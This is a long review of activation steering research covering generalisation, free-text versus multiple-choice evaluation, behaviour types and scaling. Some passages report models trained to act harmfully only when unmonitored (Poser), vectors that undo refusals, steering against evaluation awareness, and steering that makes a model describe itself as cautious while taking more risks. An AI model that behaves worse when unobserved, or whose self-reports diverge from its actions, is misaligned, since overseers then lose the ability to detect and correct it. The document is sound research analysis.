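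Turner and Kurzeja remained hopeful about conditional steering, which adds the vector only when the activations meet some condition. If a chat model goes wrong on one narrow type of request, a vector applied only to those requests could correct the responses without affecting other conversations, so side effects would matter much less. They propose this for further work and report no test of it.

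### When a prompt cannot be trusted

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a post about a paper on "one-shot" steering, replies directly to Turner. The Gemini result may show that steering adds little in ordinary use, but the author thinks the situations that matter most for safety are different. An instruction to be honest may have no effect on a deceptive model, whereas steering acts on the activations and doesn't depend on the model obeying. The post mentions an incident in which Gemini, for no apparent reason, told a user to commit suicide. The author assumes that Gemini already had a system prompt instructing it to behave well. If so, the incident shows that the prompt failed, but not that steering would have worked.

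A deceptive model is also a problem for steering because the difference-of-means recipe needs examples of the bad behaviour, and a developer may not know which inputs produce it. To reduce the need for examples, one-shot steering learns a vector from a single prompt. Let p(y | x, v) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y when the experimenter adds v to its activations. To promote y, the experimenter uses gradient descent to find the v that maximises p(y | x, v). To suppress y, the experimenter maximises 1 − p(y | x, v). Subramani and colleagues had already used the first method to make GPT-2 recite sentences. The new question was whether a vector learned on one prompt would work on others.

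The author tested this on Poser, a collection of fine-tuned models and role-play scenarios. In each scenario, an AI agent chooses between a harmful action that serves its goals and a harmless one that doesn't. Half the models were trained to choose harm only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. Using one of these models, the author trained each vector on a single prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model switch to the harmful action in 93.4% of the scenarios where it had behaved well, and subtracting it made the model switch to the harmless action in 83.4% of the scenarios where it had chosen harm. The Poser paper had earlier tested a vector made by the method of Panickssery and colleagues, also using only prompts on which the model behaved well. That vector led to harmful choices whether added or subtracted.

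The author chose the best vector by its results on the test scenarios, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, although the median vector among the longer ones also did well. In a second test, the author tried to stop chat models from refusing harmful requests. Some vectors worked on most of the requests in a standard benchmark, but the results varied widely with the training example. The author acknowledges this variation in both tests and suggests trying each vector on a few validation examples first.

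That check would be hard to run on a deceptive model. The developer can confirm that *adding* a vector makes the model misbehave, because this requires only prompts on which it normally behaves well. But the failed vector in Poser would have passed that part of the check. To confirm that *subtracting* a vector prevents harm, the developer needs prompts that lead to harm, and the method was supposed to work without them.

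The post compares one-shot steering with prompting and with other kinds of steering, but not with fine-tuning, which also doesn't rely on the model obeying an instruction. A contributor to the *theory of impact* discussion suggests that steering may be preferable because fine-tuning may build unknown new mechanisms into a model, while adding a vector is more like flipping one switch in an existing program. The contributor accepts that this holds only if each vector represents a single thing.

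Wu also makes an exception when a developer needs to suppress something reliably. A system prompt that forbids a topic is part of the same text as the user's messages, and a user can sometimes write a message that overrides it. Wu cites tests in which a learned vector withstood attacks of this kind that defeated prompting. For similar reasons, researchers have tried steering against evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

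### Steering as an experiment

A vector that controls behaviour too poorly for a product may still be useful for studying the model. A simple classifier can often read a concept from a model's activations, but *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that the model may not use what the classifier reads. Researchers can test whether the concept's direction can affect the output by adding it to the activations and watching for a change in behaviour. Combining the classifier with steering gives a stronger test than using either alone.

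Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to explain what such a test can show. If certain activations predict whether a model will refuse, a researcher can conclude that refusal is readable at that layer, but not that the layer produces it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that the intervention works under the conditions of the experiment, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the intervention will work against a new kind of attack. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that an explanation of one trained model's internals, such as the direction of a feature, doesn't by itself show that the same mechanism operates in another model or at another stage of training.

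A steering vector can change a behaviour without revealing the mechanism behind it. In the one-shot study, vectors trained on different examples to produce the same behaviour pointed in very different directions. In the refusal experiments, the author could blend two of these vectors without making the training score worse. If many different directions can produce a behaviour, finding one of them is weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction.

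*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under fairly general assumptions, that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce. Prompts consist of whole tokens, so the activations they produce are scattered points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to an activation will almost certainly give a point that isn't one of them. This supports the claim that steering can reach states that prompting can't, but it also means that when steering makes a model misbehave, there may be no prompt that puts the model in the same state. A prompt could still produce the same output through different activations, so researchers have to test prompts separately.

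Even a failed attempt at control can suggest something new about a model. The one-shot post tested a small Gemma model by beginning its answer with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician. The model typically wrote "Just kidding!" and corrected itself. Steering removed the phrase, but the model still switched to the truth, now without warning. The author first thought that the optimisation had failed. But the base model, the version before chat training, gave a consistently false answer a much lower probability than one that switched abruptly to the truth. The author concluded that the base model could already recover from a false statement.

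Steering prompted that discovery, but the key comparison was between unsteered texts. The result may also have another explanation, because the author had first shown the base model a series of accurate answers, and that alone might make a consistently false answer improbable. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) warns more generally that steering can give a misleading sense of understanding, because a researcher can change a behaviour without explaining the reasoning behind it.

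### The questions in dispute

Supporters of steering as a general method, sceptics and those who favour limited uses disagree on six questions:

- Does a vector that works on average also work on nearly every input, and can experimenters find one for most behaviours?
- Do results from one model family hold in other families and in larger, newer models?
- Can steering do anything that a good prompt, or fine-tuning on the same data, can't do as well?
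- How much fluency, accuracy and safety does a model lose at the strengths that change its behaviour?
- When researchers steer a model during a safety test, does its behaviour show how it would act in real use?
- Why does steering work for some behaviours and not others, and can researchers predict which?

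## Does a steering vector work on every input and every behaviour?

Most of the results so far are averages over many inputs. A vector can have a good average because it helps a little on every input, or because it helps a lot on some inputs and shifts the model's behaviour the wrong way on others. A developer needs to know which is true before using the vector.

A steering vector's mean effect can hide anti-steerable inputs, on which the vector pushes the behaviour the wrong way. Steerability is the slope of a line fitted to the logit difference between the answer that matches the behaviour and the other answer, measured at several steering strengths. In a hypothetical example, the differences on one question are −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, which gives a slope of 1.5. On a second question about the same behaviour, they are 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives a slope of −0.5, so this input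 is anti-steerable. The mean slope is 0.5, the same as if both questions had a slope of 0.5.

Steerability measures how strongly steering pushes the model towards the matching answer, whether or not the model's answer changes. On the first question, the unsteered model already prefers the matching answer, so steering at strength 1 only makes it more confident. On the second, the same steering leaves the model undecided between the two answers.

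### Anti-steerable inputs

Tan and colleagues were the first to report how steerability varies across inputs. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the datasets came from a large collection that a language model wrote to test other models' opinions, personalities and attitudes to things like being shut down. One question asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with "No" as option A and "Yes" as option B.

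For each dataset, the study made a difference-of-means vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and measured steerability on the remaining 50%. It tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The test questions were of the same kind as those used to make the vector, so this should have been the easy case.

Steerability still varied widely within datasets. In the best ones, such as a set about accepting a new and neutral goal, most inputs clustered around a high slope. In others, such as the set about preferring immediate rewards, the inputs formed two separate clusters, and in some datasets one cluster had negative slopes. Several datasets had nearly as many anti-steerable inputs as steerable ones. This count includes every negative slope, however small, so it doesn't show that steering did serious damage on half the questions. Still, for those behaviours, you can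 predict very little about the next input from the vector's average effect.

Tan and colleagues also checked whether they had steered the least responsive behaviours at the wrong layer. They repeated the layer search on the worst datasets, and the same layer was best for almost all of them. They suggest other explanations: the data may be poor, the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or a label such as "myopia" may cover several things that the model represents separately.

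Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues had balanced both the letters and the "Yes" and "No" answers in their examples, yet many vectors worked much better when the matching answer had a particular letter. That letter differed between datasets, and was B for the neutral-goal questions and A for a set about self-awareness. Vectors also tended to work better when the matching answer was "Yes".

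The bias that Tan and colleagues found differs from a model's ordinary habit of picking, say, option A. That habit raises or lowers the whole line, so a developer can measure it and subtract it. The bias changes the slope of the line, so subtraction doesn't correct it, and balancing the data didn't either. In some datasets, though, the format left most of the variation unexplained. Braun later found that a vector tends to steer better when the activation differences averaged to make it point in similar directions.

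Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested more directly whether a vector represents a meaning or an answer letter, by reassigning the letters after making the vector. They used NormBank, a dataset in which the same action can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. When they made the vector, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. In the tests, A might stand for expected and C for normal. A vector for the meaning "expected" should then favour A, while a vector for the letter should still favour C.

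Steering mostly followed the letter rather than the meaning. With the original assignment, steering towards the target raised its score relative to the alternative by 4.63. Under five other assignments, steering still shifted scores towards the original letters by 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift towards the original meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

These vectors came from examples with fixed letters, a practice that Tan and colleagues had avoided, so the effect is probably larger than balanced data would give. The effect also depended on the layer. The letter had clearly more influence than the meaning three quarters of the way through the models, but slightly less halfway through. On a dataset of moral judgements, where Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers, the vectors followed the meaning. A vector that scores well with one assignment of letters may control the meaning, the letter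 or some of both, and the only way to tell is to change the letters.

Newer methods have reduced the number of anti-steerable inputs but haven't eliminated them. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) set the steering strength for each prompt according to how closely the prompt's concept matched the steering vector. This moved the logit difference in the right direction on just over 77% of prompts.

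A vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect on average. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. On three of the four tasks, the standard difference-of-means vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers. They made each vector from only 20 pairs of examples and judged it by the first word of the reply (such as "Great" for positive sentiment), so a larger sample or a fuller test might have given a better result. But 20 pairs is not unusual for a quick trial of the method.

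### Changed prompts and changed subjects

Developers make a vector with one set of prompts and then use it with many others. To test whether vectors still work when the prompt changes, Tan and colleagues made them with an ordinary system prompt, then applied them after adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as telling the model that humans were watching it. In a harder test, they made the vector with a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and applied it where the user's message did the opposite.

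Behaviours that steered well under the original prompt mostly steered well under the new one. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Steering was weaker on average under the new prompt, especially in Qwen. It also tended to transfer worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, though this relationship was fairly weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46). Tan and colleagues still consider this a problem, because people usually want steering to move a model away from its normal behaviour.

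Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The difficulty therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and the examples used to represent it.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives more reassuring evidence that the average effect of steering carries over to new questions. Raj steered seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, choosing the layer and strength on one set of questions and testing the same settings on another. Steering moved the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour by 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second. When Raj shuffled the labels on the examples before making the vector, the average effect was close to zero, so the result depended on what the examples showed.

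The effect weakened more when the subject changed. Raj made sycophancy vectors from questions about language technology and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect kept its intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. But in the nine cases where the vector had a clear effect on its original subject, a median of only 46.5% of that effect remained on the new one.

### From multiple choice to free text

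Tan and colleagues tested steering only on multiple-choice questions, relying on earlier evidence that the results usually match what a model writes freely. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) challenged that assumption in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat a system prompt that told it never to let users change it, then steered it towards corrigibility. The steered model chose "yes" over "no" when asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone, but when they asked the same question without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

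This example uses one prompt and one sampled reply per format, so it shows that the two formats can disagree but not how often. Pres and colleagues used it to support their requirement that a fair test use open-ended text.

They also explained their other three requirements. Probabilities matter because the text alone can be misleading. For example, a model steered towards short-sightedness still chose to wait a year for a better car. But at the deciding word, "latter" (wait) and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, so another sample could easily have chosen "immediate". None of the unsteered model's ten most likely words was short-sighted. A measure also has to work across behaviours. Turner and colleagues could assess a wedding vector by counting words such as "bride", but there is no similar list of words for corrigibility. The comparison with the unsteered model matters because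 inputs are only informative when that model doesn't already show the behaviour.

In their own test, Pres and colleagues used 50 open-ended prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that showed the behaviour and one that showed the opposite. They then measured how steering changed the likelihood of each answer. A good vector should make the first more likely and the second less likely. They focused mainly on the cases where the unsteered model most strongly favoured the second answer.

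For truthfulness, the attention-head method of Li and colleagues made answers that matched the target behaviour more likely and opposing answers less likely, each by 0.08 on a rescaled log-likelihood. The difference-of-means vectors of Panickssery and colleagues did less well. Their corrigibility vector made opposing answers less likely by 0.04 but left matching ones almost unchanged (−0.01). Their short-sightedness vector made both kinds of answer less likely, which looks more like general disruption than control.

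This test only partly meets Pres and colleagues' own requirement for open-ended text, because the steered model scores text written by GPT-4 instead of writing its own. They acknowledge that GPT-4's phrasing may be unusual for Llama.

Two studies from 2026 did have the models write. Raj tested three behaviours with 24 open-ended prompts each, and a language-model judge scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how much of the behaviour it showed. Raj's mean scores over the four models were:

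| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it, and hallucination went up slightly whichever way Raj steered. Raj had limited the steering strength to protect accuracy on other tests, so stronger steering might have had clearer effects. No human checked the judge's scores.

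Gao and colleagues applied the vectors of Panickssery and colleagues to two Llama 2 models and used three judges to score the replies. The judges' scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180 replies. The hallucination vector worked on both multiple-choice questions and free text. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no clear effect on free text. The sycophancy vector made free text more sycophantic, although the multiple-choice score fell slightly. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss an effect on free text as well as exaggerate one.

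The two studies have similar results for sycophancy, and neither managed to increase refusal, but their results for hallucination conflict. The refusal result is surprising because Arditi and colleagues found refusal unusually easy to steer. However, they made their direction from harmful and harmless requests, whereas these two studies made their vectors from multiple-choice questions. A failed vector is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour can't be steered, because a vector made from other examples might have worked better.

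Vectors trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes also work well on written answers. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) describes vectors learned only from multiple-choice questions about social bias. When the experimenters removed the options and asked for short written answers, steering still raised the share of correct answers by an average of 6.2 percentage points across ten tasks. These questions still have right answers, so they are closer to multiple choice than a conversation would be, where a model might gradually become more sycophantic.

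The effect of steering on free text can also be mismeasured. Strong steering often produces nonsense, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that a judge may score nonsense as hallucination, which would make a broken model look successfully steered.

### What a model says about itself and what it does

Even a vector that works in free text may change only how the model talks about itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by steering four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from risk. They measured behaviour with two games from psychology, one in which the player turns over cards for a reward and one in which the player pumps up a balloon. In both games, going too far risks a loss. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one about personality and one about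 willingness to take risks.

Kocielnik and colleagues made steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into three groups. Some came from descriptions of a person, such as one who seeks thrills. Others came from the model's own choices in the games, by comparing situations where it took more risk with those where it took less. The rest came from instructions for a particular game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". To see how far answers move by chance, they also added random vectors, and they counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for the random vectors.

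The vectors made from descriptions changed self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game, and stronger steering didn't help. The vectors made from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, with a median effect 42 times the random variation, but had little effect on self-report.

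Vectors made from instructions seemed to change both behaviour, in 11 of 16 combinations, and self-report, in 24 of 32. But a vector made from an instruction to flip many cards may push the model towards large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the directions for quantities and other superficial cues, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the vectors made from choices.

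The vectors made from choices had a different weakness. They kept only 7% of their effect when moved from one game to the other. So none of the nine methods gave a vector for risk-taking in general.

The directions for self-report and behaviour were nearly at right angles, so the experimenters could combine them freely. Adding a self-report direction and a behaviour direction together moved self-report and behaviour the same way in 91% of cases. When the experimenters reversed the self-report direction, self-report and behaviour moved in opposite ways in 77% of cases. A model steered this way can describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

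This finding covers one trait in four fairly small models, and each measurement of behaviour was a single decision, read from the probabilities of the possible answers. If other traits work similarly, though, it affects a lot of earlier evidence. Many of the datasets that Tan and colleagues used consist of questions about which statements a model would make about itself. A vector could shift the answers to all of those questions as intended without changing how the model behaves.

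### Which behaviours steer well

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. All the vectors were made the same way, from instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100. Personality traits such as extraversion averaged 90.8, undesirable behaviours such as deception and power-seeking 71.3, stock characters such as a pirate or a vegan campaigner 67.1, and public figures such as Marie Curie 51.4. The model could play both stock characters and public figures when prompted, since a one-line prompt scored about 89 for each.

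Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge a role requires. For example, a vector might shift a model's style towards Marie Curie's without giving it the facts of her life.

Bas and Novak's results support this only in part. In a separate experiment that varied the steering strength, stock characters and simple matters of style had the highest peak scores, and personality traits peaked lower. Only public figures did badly in both experiments. Bas and Novak also steered every behaviour at the same layer, which may have suited some better than others.

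The high scores for undesirable behaviours may also be unreliable. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, but across all behaviours the steered replies averaged only 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, against about 88 with prompting. The judge may have counted some broken text as hallucination.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, controlled for this better. They took 36 writing preferences from PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing, and tuned each vector in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to express the trait as strongly as possible while keeping average coherence at 75 or above, where they could find such a setting.

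Six traits were among the ten most steerable in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least steerable in both: tweet style, third-person perspective, question-and-answer format, rhyme, conditional sentences and screenplay format. A few depended on the model. Emojis worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

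The vectors were tuned on short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. When the same vectors were used for writing summaries and emails, many traits became much weaker, particularly in summaries. Second-person narration and headings transferred badly in both models, while tweet style improved. The two settings used different judges and scoring scales, which may explain some of the difference. However, *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026) reports that steering can control the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries.

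Combining preferences was harder still. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two vectors at once, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. In the combinations that kept the text coherent, one trait often dominated the other. With four vectors, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested traits. Cao and colleagues had better results combining power-seeking and wealth-seeking, but those two traits are much more alike than, say, rhyme and formal tone.

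Steering tends to work well for general behaviours that can show in almost any sentence, such as tone, sentiment, sycophancy or the language of the reply. It tends to work badly when the behaviour requires something specific at a specific place, such as a rhyme at the end of a line or the right fact at the right moment in a convincing impersonation of Marie Curie. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, which suits general behaviours much better. This may also explain why capitals for occasional emphasis were easy in the PLUME experiments, while Bas and Novak found that steering often did worse than prompting at a capital-letters rule.

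The pattern has exceptions, since steering works well for bullet points but not for third-person narration. It also applies mainly to how a model writes. In the risk-taking experiments, the vector's effect depended on whether it came from the model's own decisions in the same game. A vector from a description of a bold person did not change how the model played.

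## Do results carry over to other model families and larger models?

A steering vector normally works only in the model it came from. Another model may use vectors of a different length (3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5 7B, 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), and even when the lengths match, the same direction can mean something else. Closely related models, such as two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, are an exception. So the practical question is usually whether repeating the whole procedure on a new model produces a vector that works there. It also helps if the same layer and strength settings work, because searching through all of them takes much longer than making the vector.

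Many early papers tested only one or two models, often from the Llama family. Some later results are broader, such as Srivastav's control of output language in four model families. But the largest test of published methods on new models produced poor results.

### Thirty-six models and three methods

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The methods had already worked in a handful of models.

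Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, substitute for worked examples in the prompt. The experimenter adds a function vector to the residual stream. With a task vector, the experimenter instead replaces the residual stream at one layer of a prompt without examples with the residual stream copied from the same layer of a prompt with five worked examples.

Da Silva and colleagues tested these two methods on 11 tasks: giving a word's opposite, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital, and translating single words between English and four other languages in each direction. They compared each model's accuracy using the vector with its unsteered accuracy when given five examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of model–task pairs in which the vector reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

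| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after a search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

At default settings, function vectors came within a tenth of the five-example accuracy in only one pair in five, even though the experimenters used the best layer for each. Searching over the number of heads (2 to 1,024) and the steering strength (0.5 to 64) as well raised this to 52%. But the experimenters chose the best settings on the same 50 word pairs they used for the score, so results on new words will probably be somewhat worse.

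The failures had little pattern. Function vectors for translating out of English did badly in many models. Da Silva and colleagues tried task vectors on seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, and the vectors worked reasonably well in all seven. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, improved function vectors on average but tended to make task vectors worse.

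The number of attention heads needed to build an effective function vector also varied greatly. Todd and colleagues had used ten heads for GPT-J, on the theory that a few heads carry most of the information about a task. For naming capitals, GPT-J nearly reached its best accuracy with a vector built from only two of its 448 heads. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for the same task had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. The theory therefore seems to describe some models much better than others.

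### DoLa and its scoring error

The third method, DoLa, changes decoding, the step that turns the model's scores into a choice of token. It adds no vector and leaves the activations unchanged, so it is not activation steering in the sense used so far.

DoLa relies on the "logit lens", which takes the activations at an early layer and converts them into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. For each new token, the method picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then scores each candidate token x by

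log [ q_final(x) / q_early(x) ]

and converts these scores back into probabilities, after discarding tokens that the model finds too unlikely. The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a true answer should gain more probability on the way up than a merely plausible one. Suppose the early layer gives "Sydney" 40% and "Canberra" 3% as Australia's capital, and the final layer gives them 50% and 30%. Ordinary decoding favours Sydney, but DoLa favours Canberra, whose probability has risen tenfold.

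Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. One measure was TruthfulQA's MC1, the share of questions on which the model ranks the one correct answer first. DoLa raised the MC1 score of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 0.26 to 0.32 and that of a Pythia model from 0.23 to 0.26. Five models' scores did not change. The other three got worse, and Qwen 2 72B fell the most, from 0.44 to 0.39. The paper's appendix gives different baselines for three of the ten models, and by those figures Qwen 2 7B improved slightly. On a second benchmark, which asks models to pick the factually correct continuation of a news text, most models' scores changed by a point or less.

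*Steering off Course* also identifies a scoring error in the original DoLa results. The usual way to score an answer several tokens long is to add up the logarithms of the token probabilities. These are never positive, so extra tokens cannot raise the total. The original evaluation instead added up DoLa's raw scores without converting them into probabilities. According to the paper, those scores were all positive, so each extra token raised the total and longer answers had an advantage. In a number of TruthfulQA questions, the longest answer is the correct one.

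The experimenters showed how much this bias could matter by producing it without DoLa. They took the ordinary scores from the final layer, shifted them until all were positive, added 20 to each and summed them. The first Llama's MC1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.32, as much as it had with DoLa. Mistral's score, which DoLa had not improved, rose from 0.32 to 0.36.

With correct scoring, DoLa's MC1 result for the first Llama stayed at 0.32. But its score on MC2, which measures how much probability goes to true answers as a group, fell from the published 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 without DoLa. About half of the published MC2 gain therefore came from incorrect scoring.

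### Why the same method works in one model and not another

Da Silva and colleagues have a fairly good explanation for DoLa's results. They used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low through most of the layers, then rose sharply at the same late layer. If the early layers favour neither answer, comparing them with the final layer, as DoLa does, adds little information.

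They were less successful at explaining why models differ. One guess was that the late jump might come from a second stage of pretraining on better text, which many recent models go through. But in saved versions of OLMo, whose developers publish intermediate weights, the jump appeared after only 100 billion tokens of training, long before the second stage. They also compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, types of attention and several other design features, and found no pattern that matched the failures. Gemma 2 9B, which Google had trained to imitate a larger model, did behave very differently from the rest under the logit lens, but one case is weak evidence. They suspect that the amount and quality of training data matter, but could not test this because it would require training otherwise identical models on different data, which is expensive.

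### Does the model matter more, or the dataset?

Tan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that how well a behaviour steers depends more on the dataset than on the model.

Much of the conflict arises because the two groups measured different things. Tan and colleagues used difference-of-means vectors for opinions and attitudes, while Da Silva and colleagues did not. Tan and colleagues also compared only two models, and the rank correlation of 0.77 between them reflects only how similarly the behaviours rank. If every behaviour steered half as well in one model as in the other, the correlation would still be 1. Their result therefore gives a developer reason to expect that a behaviour that is easy to steer in one model will be among the easier ones in a new model, but much less reason to expect that it will steer well enough to be useful.

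The findings differ somewhat. Da Silva and colleagues found that the ranking of tasks by how well function vectors work was hardly stable across models, so stability seems to depend on the kind of steering.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested difference-of-means vectors on 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 series. For each dataset and layer, they measured the distance between the average positive and negative activations, relative to the scatter within each group. This ratio correlated with steerability in every model, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.82. It depends on both the dataset and the model, because different models produce different activations from the same questions. A dataset therefore tends to steer well in models that separate its positive and negative activations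 cleanly, which would explain why the dataset matters so much but the model matters too.

### Does steering get weaker as models grow?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered refusal in the three sizes of Llama 2 and found that the effect shrank with size. They fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the largest effect at any layer and x is the number of parameters, in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one. Nearly all the decline therefore comes between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can also usually pass through any three points, so the good fit is no evidence that other sizes would follow it.

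Comparing models of different sizes at a fixed steering strength can also mislead. Residual stream vectors are longer in some models than in others, so the same added vector may disturb one model much more than another. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined this problem in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They steered towards simple concepts such as Paris and measured how much more likely the model became to mention Paris rather than, say, Tokyo.

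Wu and colleagues first tested steering in Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with an unscaled vector and a fixed layer and strength. Steering seemed to get steadily stronger with model size, the reverse of what Ali and colleagues found in Llama 2. But the added vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual stream's, with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues then set the strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. The effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which is compatible with no trend or a moderate rise, but not with a steep decline.

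The choice of layer could also distort the comparison. When Wu and colleagues steered every Qwen 3 model at a layer two thirds of the way up, 88% of concepts passed their checks at 1.7 billion parameters and only 25% at 14 billion. When they chose the layer and strength separately for each model, the figures were 100% and 75%. Steering also had a clear effect in all five models they tested with 24 billion parameters or more. But getting a model to mention Paris is much simpler than steering its honesty or refusal, so this is good evidence that steering still affects large models and weaker evidence that it controls complicated behaviour in them.

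Other comparisons of size give mixed results:

- In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 tended to steer better than the 32-billion one towards traits such as toxicity and sycophancy.
- *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) covers much smaller models. In the Pythia family, the average effect of steering grew about 3.4-fold between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, but levelled off after 2.8 billion.
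- *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors that change which software tool a model calls. They worked in every instruction-tuned model with at least 4 billion parameters and unevenly in smaller ones, some of which could hardly do the task without steering.
- *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering changed resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training, more in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

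Very small models may lack the ability that a vector is supposed to bring out, which would explain why steering improves with size among the smallest models. Above a few billion parameters, these studies show no consistent trend.

### False answers in Gemma 3

The forecast in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* rests partly on a small experiment that the author had Claude run on Google's Gemma 3 models. It tested how easily steering could make models of different sizes give a false answer. The question was what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in the sentence "The caracara is a(n) owl/hawk".

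At each strength, the author recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how well the steered model did on five simple Python problems. A useful strength would produce the false answer without ruining the code. The smaller models had a range of such strengths, but the larger ones had none because they became incoherent before they said "owl". The author then asked only the three smaller models two more questions, one about Australia's capital and one about a planet. Again, the usable range narrowed as the models grew.

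Three questions with one contrasting pair each are not much evidence. Unlike the other two vectors, the owl vector was made from a pair that didn't include the right answer, so it did not push directly away from "falcon". In the replies, one reader suggested that larger models might represent concepts in more complicated shapes, which a straight push would miss. Another recommended steering at more layers and asking more varied questions.

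The author thought the results were poor overall most likely because a specific false fact is an unusually hard target. Larger models may store a fact redundantly across many layers, so that steering at one layer does not override it. This fits Bas and Novak's finding that steering works better for general traits than for public figures, whose portrayal depends on particular facts. But the author still worried that the same target was harder in larger models than in smaller ones.

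A larger test supports the first point more than the second. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) used vectors for plausible wrong answers to 150 factual questions. Averaged over six strengths, the vectors produced the chosen wrong answer only 14% to 33% of the time in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. So false facts do seem hard to steer towards, even in fairly small models. Size made little difference in Qwen 2.5, the only family with two models in the test, where the rate was 24% for the 7B model and 21% for the 32B model. At the highest strength, though, 55% of the larger Qwen model's answers were incoherent, much as in the Gemma experiment.

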